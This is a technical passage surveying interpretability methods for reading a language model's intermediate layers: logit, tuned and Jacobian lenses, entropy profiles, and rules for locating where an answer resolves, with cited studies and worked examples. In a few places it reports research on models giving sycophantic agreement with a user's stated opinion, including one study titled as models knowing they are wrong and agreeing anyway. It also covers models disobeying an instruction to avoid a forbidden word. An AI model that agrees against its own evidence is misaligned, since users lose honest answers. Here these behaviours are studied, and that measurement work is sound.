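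The *answer margin* is positive exactly when the answer ranks first, and its size shows by how much. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability and that of its closest rival, so the 0.28 at layer 12 means that " Paris" is e^0.28 = 1.3 times as probable as the next token. The closest rival can change from layer to layer. In the small model it is " Lyon" at layers 4 and 8 and " the" at layer 12, a change that a plot of the margin alone would not show. To find when " Paris" overtook " Lyon", a researcher can plot the difference between those two logits.

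*Entropy* doesn't require an answer token, so it is convenient for open-ended text. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely (1.10 nats for three tokens, 10.8 for GPT-2's vocabulary). But it doesn't depend on which token has which probability. Between layers 8 and 12 of the small model, " Paris" and " Lyon" swap probabilities, so the most likely token changes while the entropy stays at 1.07 nats. A confident wrong answer can also have the same entropy as a confident right one.

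*KL divergence from the final output* compares the complete distributions, so it would detect that exchange. But because its target is the model's own output, it is always zero at the last layer, however unsure the model is. Brothers and colleagues therefore preferred the negative log probability of the model's chosen token. At the last layer, this averaged 0.43 when the model was right and 1.91 when it was wrong, whereas KL divergence would have been zero in both cases.

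Locating an answer takes more than one score. When the answer token is known, the margin and the rank together are enough for most purposes. Entropy is a poor substitute for them because it cannot show which answer a layer favours.

### Cheaper approximations

Skipping the normalisation is the least useful shortcut because it saves almost no computation. For GPT-2 XL, the normalisation takes a few thousand operations, while multiplying one state by the unembedding matrix takes about 80 million multiplications. *LLM Microscope* (2025) nevertheless writes the lens as W_U h, without the normalisation. Such a formula is sometimes only a simplification, so the code is the better guide to what researchers computed.

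Omitting the normalisation affects some scores more than others. RMS normalisation without a learned gain divides all the logits at a layer by the same positive number, so omitting it leaves ranks unchanged. Ranks can change if there is a learned gain, and margins, probabilities and entropy change in either case. In the small model, the unnormalised margin of " Paris" falls from −0.4 at layer 4 to −2 at layer 8, and entropy falls from 1.09 nats to 0.83 and then to 0.44 at layer 12. The model seems to grow steadily more certain, but the entropy computed with normalisation is constant.

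Very short vectors have the opposite problem. *Backward Lens* (2024) applies the lens to gradients, which are used to update a model's weights during training. Gradients close to zero length decoded to much the same tokens as a vector of zeros. Normalising them first produced more tokens related to the target.

Scoring only the candidate tokens saves far more computation. Scoring four option letters uses four rows of the unembedding matrix, or 6,400 multiplications in GPT-2 XL. The candidates' logits, the differences between them and their ranks within the set are all exact, but the full-vocabulary rank, probability and entropy are no longer available. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) applies this method to counting tasks, checking at each of 36 layers whether the correct count scores highest among the numbers 1 to 20.

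Restricting the set also raises the candidates' probabilities. With only " Paris" and " Lyon" as candidates, " Paris" has a probability of 0.64 at layer 12 of the small model instead of 0.43. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) computed confidence with and without this restriction for models that label news as real or fake by answering A or B. For the large effects, the two calibration errors (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) differed by at most about 0.05. This agreement mostly applies to the final output, because ordinary words often ranked first in the middle layers of these models too.

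Cosine similarity compares the directions of the state and a token's vector, ignoring their lengths. Brothers and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL the cosine between the state and the most likely next token's embedding rises through the layers. Like the normalised lens, cosine similarity doesn't change when only the state's length grows. But it also ignores the length of the token's vector, which the model uses. In the small model, the cosine for " Paris" rises from 0.6 at layers 4 and 8 to 0.8 at layer 12, as the state turns towards " Paris". The cosine for " the" is 0.99 at all three layers, so a ranking by cosine would put " the" first even at layer 12, where the model's output is " Paris". Cosine similarity can therefore track one token across layers, but it is unreliable for identifying the top token.

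### Entropy-Lens

The most developed use of entropy as a layer score is in *Entropy-Lens* by Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), first released in 2025. They compute the entropy of the logit-lens distribution after every layer and call the resulting list an entropy profile. For a longer text, they compute one profile per generated token, then average the profiles or join them end to end.

They interpret a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as "expansion", meaning more candidate tokens, and a fall as "pruning", meaning fewer. To test this, they define a layer's candidates as the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.6. In four Llama and Gemma models, changes in entropy and changes in the number of candidates had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 (1 would mean that ranking by either gives the same order). Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates.

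This supports using entropy as a rough count of candidates, but the count doesn't show which tokens they are. In the small model, the two candidates are " Lyon" and " the" at layer 8, and " Paris" and " the" at layer 12. The entropy is the same at both layers, so it shows neither expansion nor pruning, even though the winner changes. This also doesn't establish that the model "considers" these tokens. The output step would favour them if the later layers did nothing, but the later layers may use the state quite differently.

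Ali and colleagues compared entropy profiles from 12 models as they generated text from a blank prompt. The models came from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 100 million to 9 billion parameters. The profiles grouped by family. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In Llama models, it started low, rose and stayed high for many layers, then fell again at the end. Once the researchers rescaled depth to run from 0 to 1, small and large models in the same family had similar curves. The Llama profiles suggest that low entropy does not always mean the answer is resolved, since a model is unlikely to have settled on its next token in its first few layers.

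A simple classifier, which labels each profile by its nearest neighbours, identified the model family with an F1 score of 98%. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect. The classifier also identified which of four size classes a model belonged to, with an F1 score of 96%, so profiles within a family still differ by size. The researchers split the data into training and test sets at random. If profiles from the same model were in both sets, the classifier could have scored well by recognising individual models.

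Profiles also differed by task. Ali and colleagues gave six models short stories with instructions to continue the story, count its words or identify its main idea or subject, using 800 prompts for each kind of task. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a random example of a class above a random example from outside that class, was between 95% and 98%, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the signal probably comes from differences in what the model writes, since a word count and a story continuation leave different numbers of plausible next tokens. But other layers besides the last also carried some of the signal. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B, the first layer alone gave 68%, the middle layer 79%, the last layer 77% and the full profile 90%.

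Poems, scientific pieces and chat logs were about as easy to tell apart, with AUCs of 97% to 99%. These results barely changed when the researchers replaced Shannon entropy with Rényi entropy, a generalisation that can give rare tokens more or less weight. Telling right answers from wrong ones was much harder, with AUCs of 67% to 74%.

In the final experiment, Ali and colleagues found the layers where entropy rose most and fell most for each MMLU question. They then skipped 10% to 50% of the layers by setting their contributions to zero, choosing those with the largest rises, those with the largest falls, or layers at random. In the Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping layers with large rises reduced accuracy more than skipping layers with large falls. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B showed the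 reverse.

The layers with large entropy changes matter, but it is less clear whether this is because they expand or prune the candidates. Llama's entropy starts low and climbs to a plateau, so its largest rise probably comes early. Removing an early layer may damage everything that depends on it, regardless of how the entropy changes there. Skipping random layers does not control for depth, so a better comparison would skip layers at similar depths with small entropy changes.

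The paper also shows why the last-layer check is worth running on published code. Its formula for the profile omits the final normalisation, but its short example program for GPT-2 applies it to every state that the Transformers library returns. For GPT-2, the last of these states is already normalised, so the program normalises it a second time and the last point of the profile is wrong. The main experiments used a different library, TransformerLens, so the example does not establish that the published profiles have the same fault.

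## Picking the layer from the curve

A curve shows how the answer scores at each layer. Turning it into a resolution layer takes a rule, and the common rules can disagree even when the curve contains no noise. In this invented example, the logit lens ranks the answer token at each layer of an eight-layer model:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the answer | 900 | 300 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

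With r(ℓ) as the rank after layer ℓ, four rules give these results:

| Rule | Resolution layer | Here |
|---|---|---|
| First top rank | The first ℓ with r(ℓ) = 1 | 4 |
| Stability | The first ℓ with rank 1 there and at every later layer | 6 |
| Largest jump | The ℓ with the largest r(ℓ−1) − r(ℓ) | 2 |
| Threshold | The first ℓ with r(ℓ) ≤ k | 3 if k = 50, 4 if k = 10 |

The jump rule picks layer 2 because the answer rises 600 places in rank there, although 299 tokens still score higher. On a logarithmic scale, the same rule picks layer 3, where the answer's rank number falls by a factor of 25. The first two rules correspond to the answer being readable and being stable, while the other two don't require the answer to rank first at any layer.

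Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, applied the first two rules to the same runs of a 12-layer GPT-2. Each prompt contained several documents, one of which held the answer. When that document was in the middle of a long prompt, the right token first ranked top at about the same layer as in other prompts, but it took many more layers to become final. Using the first rule alone, Kongmanee would have seen little effect from the document's position.

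The stability rule was used earlier in image classification. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, classified an image at each layer by a vote of the 30 training images with the most similar states. An image's "prediction depth" was the earliest layer from which the result of the vote always matched the network's final class. The network classified images with a small prediction depth correctly more often.

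The layer after which a language model's top token never changes is often called the saturation layer. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended this definition to lower-ranked tokens and found that in GPT-2 XL, tokens tend to become fixed in order of rank. But the same order appeared, up to the fourth-ranked token, in a GPT-2 XL with random weights. An untrained model has learned nothing it could use to decide, so a fixed ranking is not by itself evidence of a decision. The saturation rule also returns a layer for every prompt if it tracks the model's own output.

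### The Hard Decision Layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal make the most explicit claim that a model settles its answer at one layer. Their July 2026 study covers four instruction-tuned models and four multiple-choice datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (combining several facts), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). They drew 100 questions from each dataset and cut each one to four options.

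At every layer, they ranked the model's final choice among the four letters and averaged that rank over the questions. The "hard decision layer" is the layer where this average falls most steeply, so it is a version of the jump rule. The printed formula has the sign reversed. It takes the maximum of the current layer's average rank minus the previous layer's, which would pick the layer where the final choice's rank worsens most. The reported ranks match the description in words, so the mistake seems confined to the formula.

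| Model | Hard decision layer | Depth | CommonsenseQA accuracy before | After | At the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 63% | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 69% | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 80% | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether the "before" and "after" figures are accuracies at the two neighbouring layers or averages over all earlier and all later layers. Qwen's result is striking either way. The larger models resolve their answers at a smaller fraction of their depth, but four models from four makers are too few to establish a trend with size.

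The rule picked the same layer on all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral, but on SuperGPQA its choice moved from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. Llama's final accuracy on that dataset was 32%, which is within the range that guessing can produce on 100 questions and lower than its 41% after layer 23. Its steepest fall in average rank was also small, from 2.11 to 1.58, compared with 2.42 to 1.01 for Qwen on CommonsenseQA. When no single drop stands out in a curve, a few questions can change which layer the rule picks.

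Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal then varied the training and the format of the questions.

- **Fine-tuning.** They trained Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 further questions per dataset. The layer stayed the same in seven of the eight combinations. The exception was again Llama on SuperGPQA, where it moved from 23 back to 18.
- **Number of options.** With three, four or five options on QASC, the layer remained 25 in Qwen and 18 in Llama.
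- **Labels.** Replacing the letters with 1/2/3/4 or i/ii/iii/iv didn't move the layer either. But with roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 27% to 57% there and reached 77% at the last layer. With letters it had gone from 31% to 70% and gained just 2 points more. Llama already had 42% before layer 18 with roman numerals and 43% with arabic ones, well above chance.

The steepest layer is therefore fairly robust within each model, but this doesn't establish the paper's proposal that the model "commits" to its answer there.

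The average ranks set bounds on how many questions were still open, meaning that the eventual choice did not yet rank first. For Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the eventual choice had an average rank of 1.01 at layer 25, so over 100 questions it ranked first on 99 and second on one. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, the average at layer 18 was 1.97, a total of 97 places short of first. A letter can be at most three places short, so at least 33 of the 100 questions were still open. By the same arithmetic, Qwen had at most 9 open questions on any dataset, while each of the other models had at least 11 on every dataset.

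"Commitment" thus describes Qwen's readout much better than the other models'. It is also doubtful that one could remove the 14 layers after Llama's hard decision layer and keep competitive accuracy, as has been suggested. The table's figures imply a loss of about 17 percentage points on CommonsenseQA.

Even in Qwen, all the evidence comes from the readout, and a different lens might show the answer at an earlier layer. A jump in accuracy can also come from a change unrelated to the question. Suppose that from layer 20 to layer 30 the right letter's logit is 1 higher than the others', but up to layer 24 the lens adds 5 to C on every question. C ranks first every time until the added 5 disappears at layer 25. Accuracy then jumps from 25%, if the right answers are spread evenly, to 100%, although the part of the state that depends on the question hasn't changed. Subtracting each letter's average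 logit at each layer would reveal this, but the study doesn't do so.

Interventions on Llama partly support the claim. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that copying the model's states begins to transfer its choice of letter sharply at the 18th layer. But they also found that a user's stated opinion starts to influence the choice several layers earlier, where the logit lens shows nothing.

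### What an average curve can hide

A steep average curve shows that many questions changed together. Qwen's average rank on CommonsenseQA fell by 1.41, and the rank for one question can fall by at most 3, so at least 47 of the 100 questions improved at that layer. A shallow curve is harder to interpret. In the invented cases below, every question settles abruptly, and the eventual choice has an average rank of 2.5 before a question settles and a rank of 1 afterwards.

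| When 100 questions settle | Fall in the average rank | Layer given by the jump rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at layer 15 | 1.5 at layer 15 | 15 |
| Ten at each layer from 11 to 20 | 0.15 at each of ten layers | A ten-way tie |
| 60 at layer 10, 40 at layer 20 | 0.9 at layer 10, 0.6 at layer 20 | 10 |

In the second case the curve slopes gently, and a reader might conclude that the model refines its answers gradually. In the third, the jump rule gives a layer that is wrong for 40 questions. Averaging each question's own layer instead gives layer 14, where no question settles. Llama's two layers on SuperGPQA could reflect two groups like these, but we can't tell from the published averages.

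Outliers distort an average rank more when the ranking covers the whole vocabulary than when it covers only four letters. If the answer ranks first on 99 questions and 20,000th on one, the average rank is about 201. A median or an average of log ranks is less sensitive to outliers.

It is better to apply the rule to each question separately and report the distribution of layers, including the share of questions that never resolve. *Darkness Visible* (2026) does this for 204,800 tokens in the 12-layer GPT-2, using a tuned lens (a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer). No single layer could summarise the results, because the layer at which the correct next token first ranked top was spread over the whole depth, with no more than about 6% of the tokens at any one layer. For 53% of the tokens, the correct next token never ranked top.

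The median of the distribution also needs an interval, which is usually computed by bootstrap. Each repetition draws 100 questions with replacement from the original 100 and recomputes the median layer. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For a layer taken from an average curve, each repetition redoes the whole calculation, including the averaging. If half of the repetitions give layer 18 and the other half give layer 23, the data don't support naming either layer.

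### False onsets

With the threshold rule, a score on a noisy curve can also cross the threshold by chance. A common safeguard is to require several consecutive layers to score above it. This helps less than it would if the noise at each layer were independent, because each layer only adds to the state it receives, so neighbouring layers tend to share their errors.

Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, tested the safeguard on synthetic data with 65 layers and a weak signal that began at layer 20. They scored each layer with a probe, a classifier trained on the states. When the noise in neighbouring layers had a correlation of 0.9, requiring three consecutive layers put the onset at layer 1, while requiring five put it at layer 20. The bootstrap interval for the second estimate was still 22 layers wide, so they recommend treating an onset with such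 a wide interval as unresolved, even though the estimate was correct here.

They also measured how often each rule finds a false onset. On a real protein-folding model, they shuffled the labels within each protein and retrained the probes, using the same shuffle at every layer to preserve the correlation between layers. The three-layer rule found an onset in 12% to 17% of the resulting curves, and the five-layer rule in 4% to 7%, close to the intended 5%.

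The number five does not apply to every model and score, because the correlation varies between them. A researcher can still use the procedure with a logit lens by scoring each question for the answer to another question, keeping the same pairing at every layer, and counting how many of the resulting curves have an "onset".

Varying the threshold is a simpler check. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) looks for the layer where models begin to concentrate attention on one position regardless of the text. Across 24 combinations of settings, the median onset was always layer 4 in Qwen2.5 and layer 7 in Qwen3, but it shifted in two GLM models, which a single setting would not have revealed.

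### Different measures of the same choice

Different scores can disagree about the layer even more than different rules do. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 24-layer model, questions with two documents that support incompatible answers. For example, one document dates the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. The model often answers from one document without mentioning the conflict. To find when it picks a side, they compared three measures on 30 questions:

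| Measure | Median onset |
|---|---|
| Logit-lens margin between the first tokens of the two answers | Layer 4.5 |
| Activity of selected MLP neurons that predict the chosen document | Layer 11 |
| A measure based on attention alone | Layer 15 |

The first and last medians are more than ten layers apart in a 24-layer model. Assefa and Cho infer that the model first favors one of the tokens and commits to an answer later, and that the neurons reflect the commitment. This is plausible, but at layer 4 or 5 the margin may reflect how common the two tokens are rather than anything in the documents. The paper also doesn't define the onset rule behind these medians or give their spread, which matters with only 30 questions.

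A small patching experiment links attention to the neuron measure. Assefa and Cho paired prompts that had the same documents in opposite orders and copied the outputs of individual attention heads between the runs. Copying the output of one head in layer 11 recovered about 65% of the neuron signal at that layer, averaged over 14 pairs. They call this result preliminary, and they measured the effect on the internal signal, not on the model's answer.

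Stronger causal evidence comes from layer 13, where a direction in the residual stream separates the two choices. When this direction was added, 74.7% of answers came from the second document, up from 51.5%. Subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2%, and adding a random direction of the same size left it near 52%. So the state around layer 13 can influence the choice, but these results don't show that the choice is first made there.

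*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) gives another example, from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles text, sound and images. The word for a target emotion entered the logit lens's top 50 at a median of layer 23. A probe for the emotion had reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, and adding an emotion direction changed the output most at layer 19. Someone who used the logit lens to choose where to intervene would have picked a layer four layers after the most effective one.

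### Early guesses

A token that reaches the top rank in an early layer usually loses it by the last layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, cut Wikipedia passages at random points and used a tuned lens to track the predicted next token through the layers of four models. At the first layer of the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with only about a third of the final predictions. Roughly 80% of these frequent guesses had changed by the last layer, as had almost all early guesses of rarer tokens.

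Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". Early layers have gathered little context, and without context a very common token is the best guess. The plain logit lens instead gives mostly rare tokens at the early layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its poor decoding there. When they retrained the tuned lens with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" still dominated the early guesses, so the lens's training doesn't seem to cause the pattern.

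Common tokens can therefore have an early onset just because they are default guesses. The model's final token first ranked top around layer 5 on average when it was a determiner such as "the", and close to layer 20 when it was a noun, verb or adjective. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easy words need fewer layers. But if "the" is the default guess at layer 5, it will rank first there whenever it is also the final token. They found the same ordering when they used the last crossing of each rank threshold instead of the first, but this doesn't rule out the default-guess explanation, because a default that matches the final token never has to change. A more direct check would be to count how often "the" ranks first at layer 5 when the final token is something else.

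The results for multi-token answers are harder to explain by frequency. In Pythia, the first token of a correct three-token answer reached the top rank around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. This makes sense because earlier tokens make later ones easier to predict, as "New" does for "York".

On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options rise to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network and compete in the second half. They put the boundary between these phases at the first layer where the top four tokens are exactly the four options, or the top two when there are two. A single stray token can upset this rule. In Llama-3-8B, "neutral" stayed near the top although the only options were "positive" and "negative", and a lower-case option letter sometimes took one of the four places. In these cases the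 boundary was later than the change in the model's behaviour that they measured by copying states between runs.

Default answers appear in the second phase too. On the sentiment task, "positive" outranked "negative" on average until the last layer. If the right answer is "positive", a rule that picks the first layer where the right answer ranks top may pick one in the middle of the network, where "positive" would also have outranked "negative" for a negative review.

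### Curves that rise and then fall

Some answers rank first at one layer but lose that rank by the last. The GPT-2 figures in *Darkness Visible* imply that this is fairly common. The correct token ranked first at some layer for 47% of tokens, but at the last layer for only 39%, so for about 8% it ranked first only at earlier layers. A first-top-rank rule counts these tokens as resolved, while the stability rule applied to the correct token excludes them.

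In Rana's experiment with forbidden words in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the forbidden word's probability rose and then fell when the model complied, but kept rising when it disobeyed. A threshold on probability could therefore mark the forbidden word as resolved shortly before the model writes something else.

To see which parts of the model cause the difference, Rana split the word's final logit into the amount each attention and feed-forward block adds. On prompts where the model would have been very likely to use the word if it weren't forbidden, the last feed-forward block added 12.4 logits when the model used the word anyway and 9.7 when it avoided it. The last attention block subtracted 0.8 and 1.2 respectively. So the last layer overall raised the forbidden word's logit even when the model complied. The word's probability can still fall if the layer adds more to competing tokens.

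Rana also ran 250 of the prompts without the instruction and copied the last position's state from each of these runs into the run with the instruction. Copying at any layer up to 17 (counting from 0) changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. Later layers could still attend to the instruction at other positions, so this doesn't rule out that the instruction affects the early layers. Copying at layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24 in the cases where the model had complied. Where it had disobeyed, copying at layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, so in those cases the instruction had made the state more favourable to the word.

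A fall like this doesn't always occur. Liu found a fall when every worked example had the same label, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* found one in letter counting. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tracks a logit-lens difference on prompts where the user states an opinion. The difference peaked at 73% of the depth in Gemma-2-2B and at 94% in Mistral-7B, then weakened in both. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was largest at the last layer.

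When a curve falls, it is useful to report the first and last layers where the answer led and the token that replaced it, since one layer is not enough. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues point out that the largest of several dozen noisy values is likely to be too high. The height of the peak should therefore be measured on questions that were not used to choose its layer.

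## Correcting for changes in representation between layers

With the logit lens, a late onset can mean either that the answer forms late or that it forms earlier in a format the lens can't decode. The rules for picking a layer don't correct for this, because they all take the curve as given. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens try to correct for it by translating each layer's state before decoding it, but the two can place the onset at very different layers on the same prompt.

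### How the logit lens misreads early states

The direction that represents a feature can change from layer to layer. Nora Belrose and colleagues measured this in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) by comparing the covariance of the states at different layers, which describes how the states' dimensions vary together across texts. In Pythia-12B, an open model from EleutherAI, the covariances were less similar the further apart two layers were, and the last layer's covariance often differed sharply from those of all earlier layers.

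Some states also have a few dimensions with very large values, which distort the final normalisation. RMS normalisation turns (0, 1, 2, 1) into (0, 0.82, 1.63, 0.82), but (100, 1, 2, 1) into (2.00, 0.02, 0.04, 0.02), so a single large value makes the other three about 40 times smaller. In Pythia-12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4. If later layers cancel a large value before the end, the lens decodes something that the model's output step never receives.

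Later layers may also add nearly the same vector on every prompt, and the logit lens omits this constant. In the two-dimensional model used earlier, the state is (3, 4) after layer 8 and (8, 6) after layer 12, so the last four layers add (5, 2). The logit lens at layer 8 ranks " Lyon" first, although the model will output " Paris". If the last four layers add (5, 2) on every prompt, the model has already finished all the computation that depends on the prompt by layer 8.

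Belrose and colleagues measured the resulting bias by averaging each token's logit-lens probability over many texts and comparing this with its average in the model's final output. In EleutherAI's GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Roughly speaking, a typical token's average probability was 16 to 32 times lower under the lens than in the final output. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

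Because of this bias, a logit-lens curve is a poor record of how a model responds to evidence. If a token's probability rises between layer 10 and the last layer on nearly every text, one could correct the layer-10 probability without looking at the prompt.

The logit lens fails on some models. In BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and Meta's OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

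### The tuned lens

The tuned lens inserts a trained matrix A(ℓ) and a bias vector b(ℓ) before the usual output step:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

The matrix can undo a rotation or shrink an oversized dimension, and the bias can supply the missing constant. Training starts with the identity matrix and a bias of zero, so each layer's lens begins as a logit lens. Training then adjusts A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) to minimise the average of D(P‖Q), where P is the model's final distribution and Q is the lens's, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because the target is the model's own output, right or wrong, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts the model lacks. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all.

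The trained lens had far less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in all the model families tested. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B worked well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so researchers may not need a new lens for every fine-tuned version.

*Darkness Visible* shows how much the correction matters at each layer of the 12-layer GPT-2. The table gives the percentage of tokens for which each lens ranked the correct next token first. Layer numbers start at 0, and "Emb." is the embedding before any layer has run.

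| Layer | Emb. | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 17.0 | 22.7 | 29.5 | 34.4 | 39.0 |
| Tuned lens | 3.5 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 11.7 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 19.0 | 24.6 | 29.7 | 34.9 | 37.3 | 39.0 |

The accuracy gap between the two lenses is widest at layer 6, at 8.2 points, and vanishes at the last layer. How much the choice of lens shifts the onset depends on the accuracy threshold. Accuracy first passes 10% at layer 2 with the tuned lens and layer 6 with the logit lens, but it first passes 30% at layer 9 with the tuned lens and layer 10 with the logit lens. With both lenses, accuracy climbs fastest from about layer 7.

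The shift can be larger for a single prompt. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) decodes what individual components add to the residual stream as a model links "best of times" to "worst". The relevant components are legible only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but with the tuned lens, a feed-forward unit at layer 3 already promotes "worst" and one at layer 5 decodes to "opposite".

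Training a correction doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the positions where language models receive image patches, and counted how many patches gave an interpretable readout. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens in three of four pairings of a language model with an image encoder, and gained 1.8 percentage points in the fourth. In one pairing it helped in the early layers but lost 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31. A possible reason is that the lens learns to match the model's next-token output, which at an image patch may have little to do with what the patch shows.

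Belrose and colleagues also tested the tuned lens causally. They searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's own states. These directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too, so the lens relies on features that the model uses. However, this does not show that the model has the answer at that layer. For example, removing a feature that means "a colour comes next" would disturb both the lens and the model, but the lens could output "red" because of that feature even if the model had not yet resolved which colour was correct.

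### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026). The lens has one matrix per layer and no bias, and each matrix comes from measuring the model's sensitivity rather than from training.

1. Choose a prompt, a layer ℓ, a source position t, and a target position t′ that is the same as t or later.
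2. Compute how the final state at t′ responds to a tiny change in h(ℓ) at t. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the final state's i-th number per unit change in the j-th number of h(ℓ).
3. Average these matrices over prompts, source positions and target positions to get J(ℓ) = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)].
4. Decode with p(ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))).

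At a single position, the final state is h(ℓ) + F, where F is everything the later layers add. The Jacobian is therefore I + ∂F/∂h(ℓ), where I is the identity matrix. If F didn't depend on h(ℓ), the second term would be zero and J(ℓ) would equal I, which gives the logit lens. The correction is therefore how F typically changes with h(ℓ).

The lens uses an average Jacobian, but the later layers' response to a change in the state differs between prompts. Suppose the state is a single number h, which the later layers turn into h + 4 × max(0, h − 1). The derivative is 1 on a prompt where h is 0.5 and 5 on a prompt where h is 3. Multiplying each h by the average derivative, 3, gives estimated final values of 1.5 and 9, while the true ones are 0.5 and 11. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reduces this error by sorting each layer's states into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobians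 within each cluster, and combining the eight matrices with fitted weights.

A constant has a derivative of zero, so the Jacobian lens leaves it out, as the logit lens does. In the small model, a tuned lens could learn the bias (5, 2) and would then rank " Paris" first even for a state of (0, 0), which contains no information. The Jacobian lens maps (0, 0) to (0, 0), which favours no token.

The difference between the two matrices is subtler. Stein's lemma, a result in statistics, implies that if the states were normally distributed and the final state depended only on h(ℓ), the average derivative would equal the best-fitting linear map. Linear regression from h(ℓ) to the final state would then give the same matrix as the Jacobian lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) works out how the two matrices differ when the states are not normal and the later layers are not linear. In real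 models, the final state also depends on other positions, which the later layers read. The Jacobian measures only the effect of changing the state, while a regression can also reflect that states about a certain kind of question tend to precede a certain answer, even if changing the state would not produce that answer.

The size of J(ℓ) isn't meaningful by itself. *Gathered, Not Admitted* points out that one can multiply the residual stream at layer ℓ by any positive number a and adjust the surrounding weights so that the model computes the same function. This makes the Jacobian smaller by a factor of a and the state larger by the same factor. Their product is unchanged, so the ranks in the readout can be compared across layers, but the magnitudes of the Jacobians can't.

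Fitting the lens takes one backward pass (the computation that yields derivatives) for every dimension of the residual stream, on every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, but their lens beat the other two even when fitted on 10. For a model with 5,000 dimensions, 10 prompts require 50,000 backward passes. After that, each readout requires one extra matrix multiplication. The website Neuronpedia has fitted lenses for dozens of open models and shares them in a repository called *jacobian lens*.

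### Three lenses on one model

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so a depth of 38 means 38% of the way through the model, give or take about 4 points.

To answer one prompt, the model has to work out that a description refers to Mars, which the prompt doesn't name, and then give the planet's colour. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below depth 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from depth 38 onward.

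A researcher who looked for the first layer where the tuned lens ranks "red" highest would conclude that the model resolves the question at depth 38. According to the Jacobian lens, the model at that depth has only just begun to represent that the question is about a colour. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens picks up early signs of what kind of token comes next and gives the most likely token of that kind. Similarly, it gives the next letter on a protein sequence and whitespace at a line break in a poem.

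In the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens because of its bias term, a vector that is the same for every prompt and so can't contain information about any particular prompt. Up to depth 33, the two lenses' token vectors point in nearly the same directions (their cosine similarity is about 0.9), so training has barely moved the tuned lens's matrix from the identity. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias term, the two lenses gave almost identical distributions.

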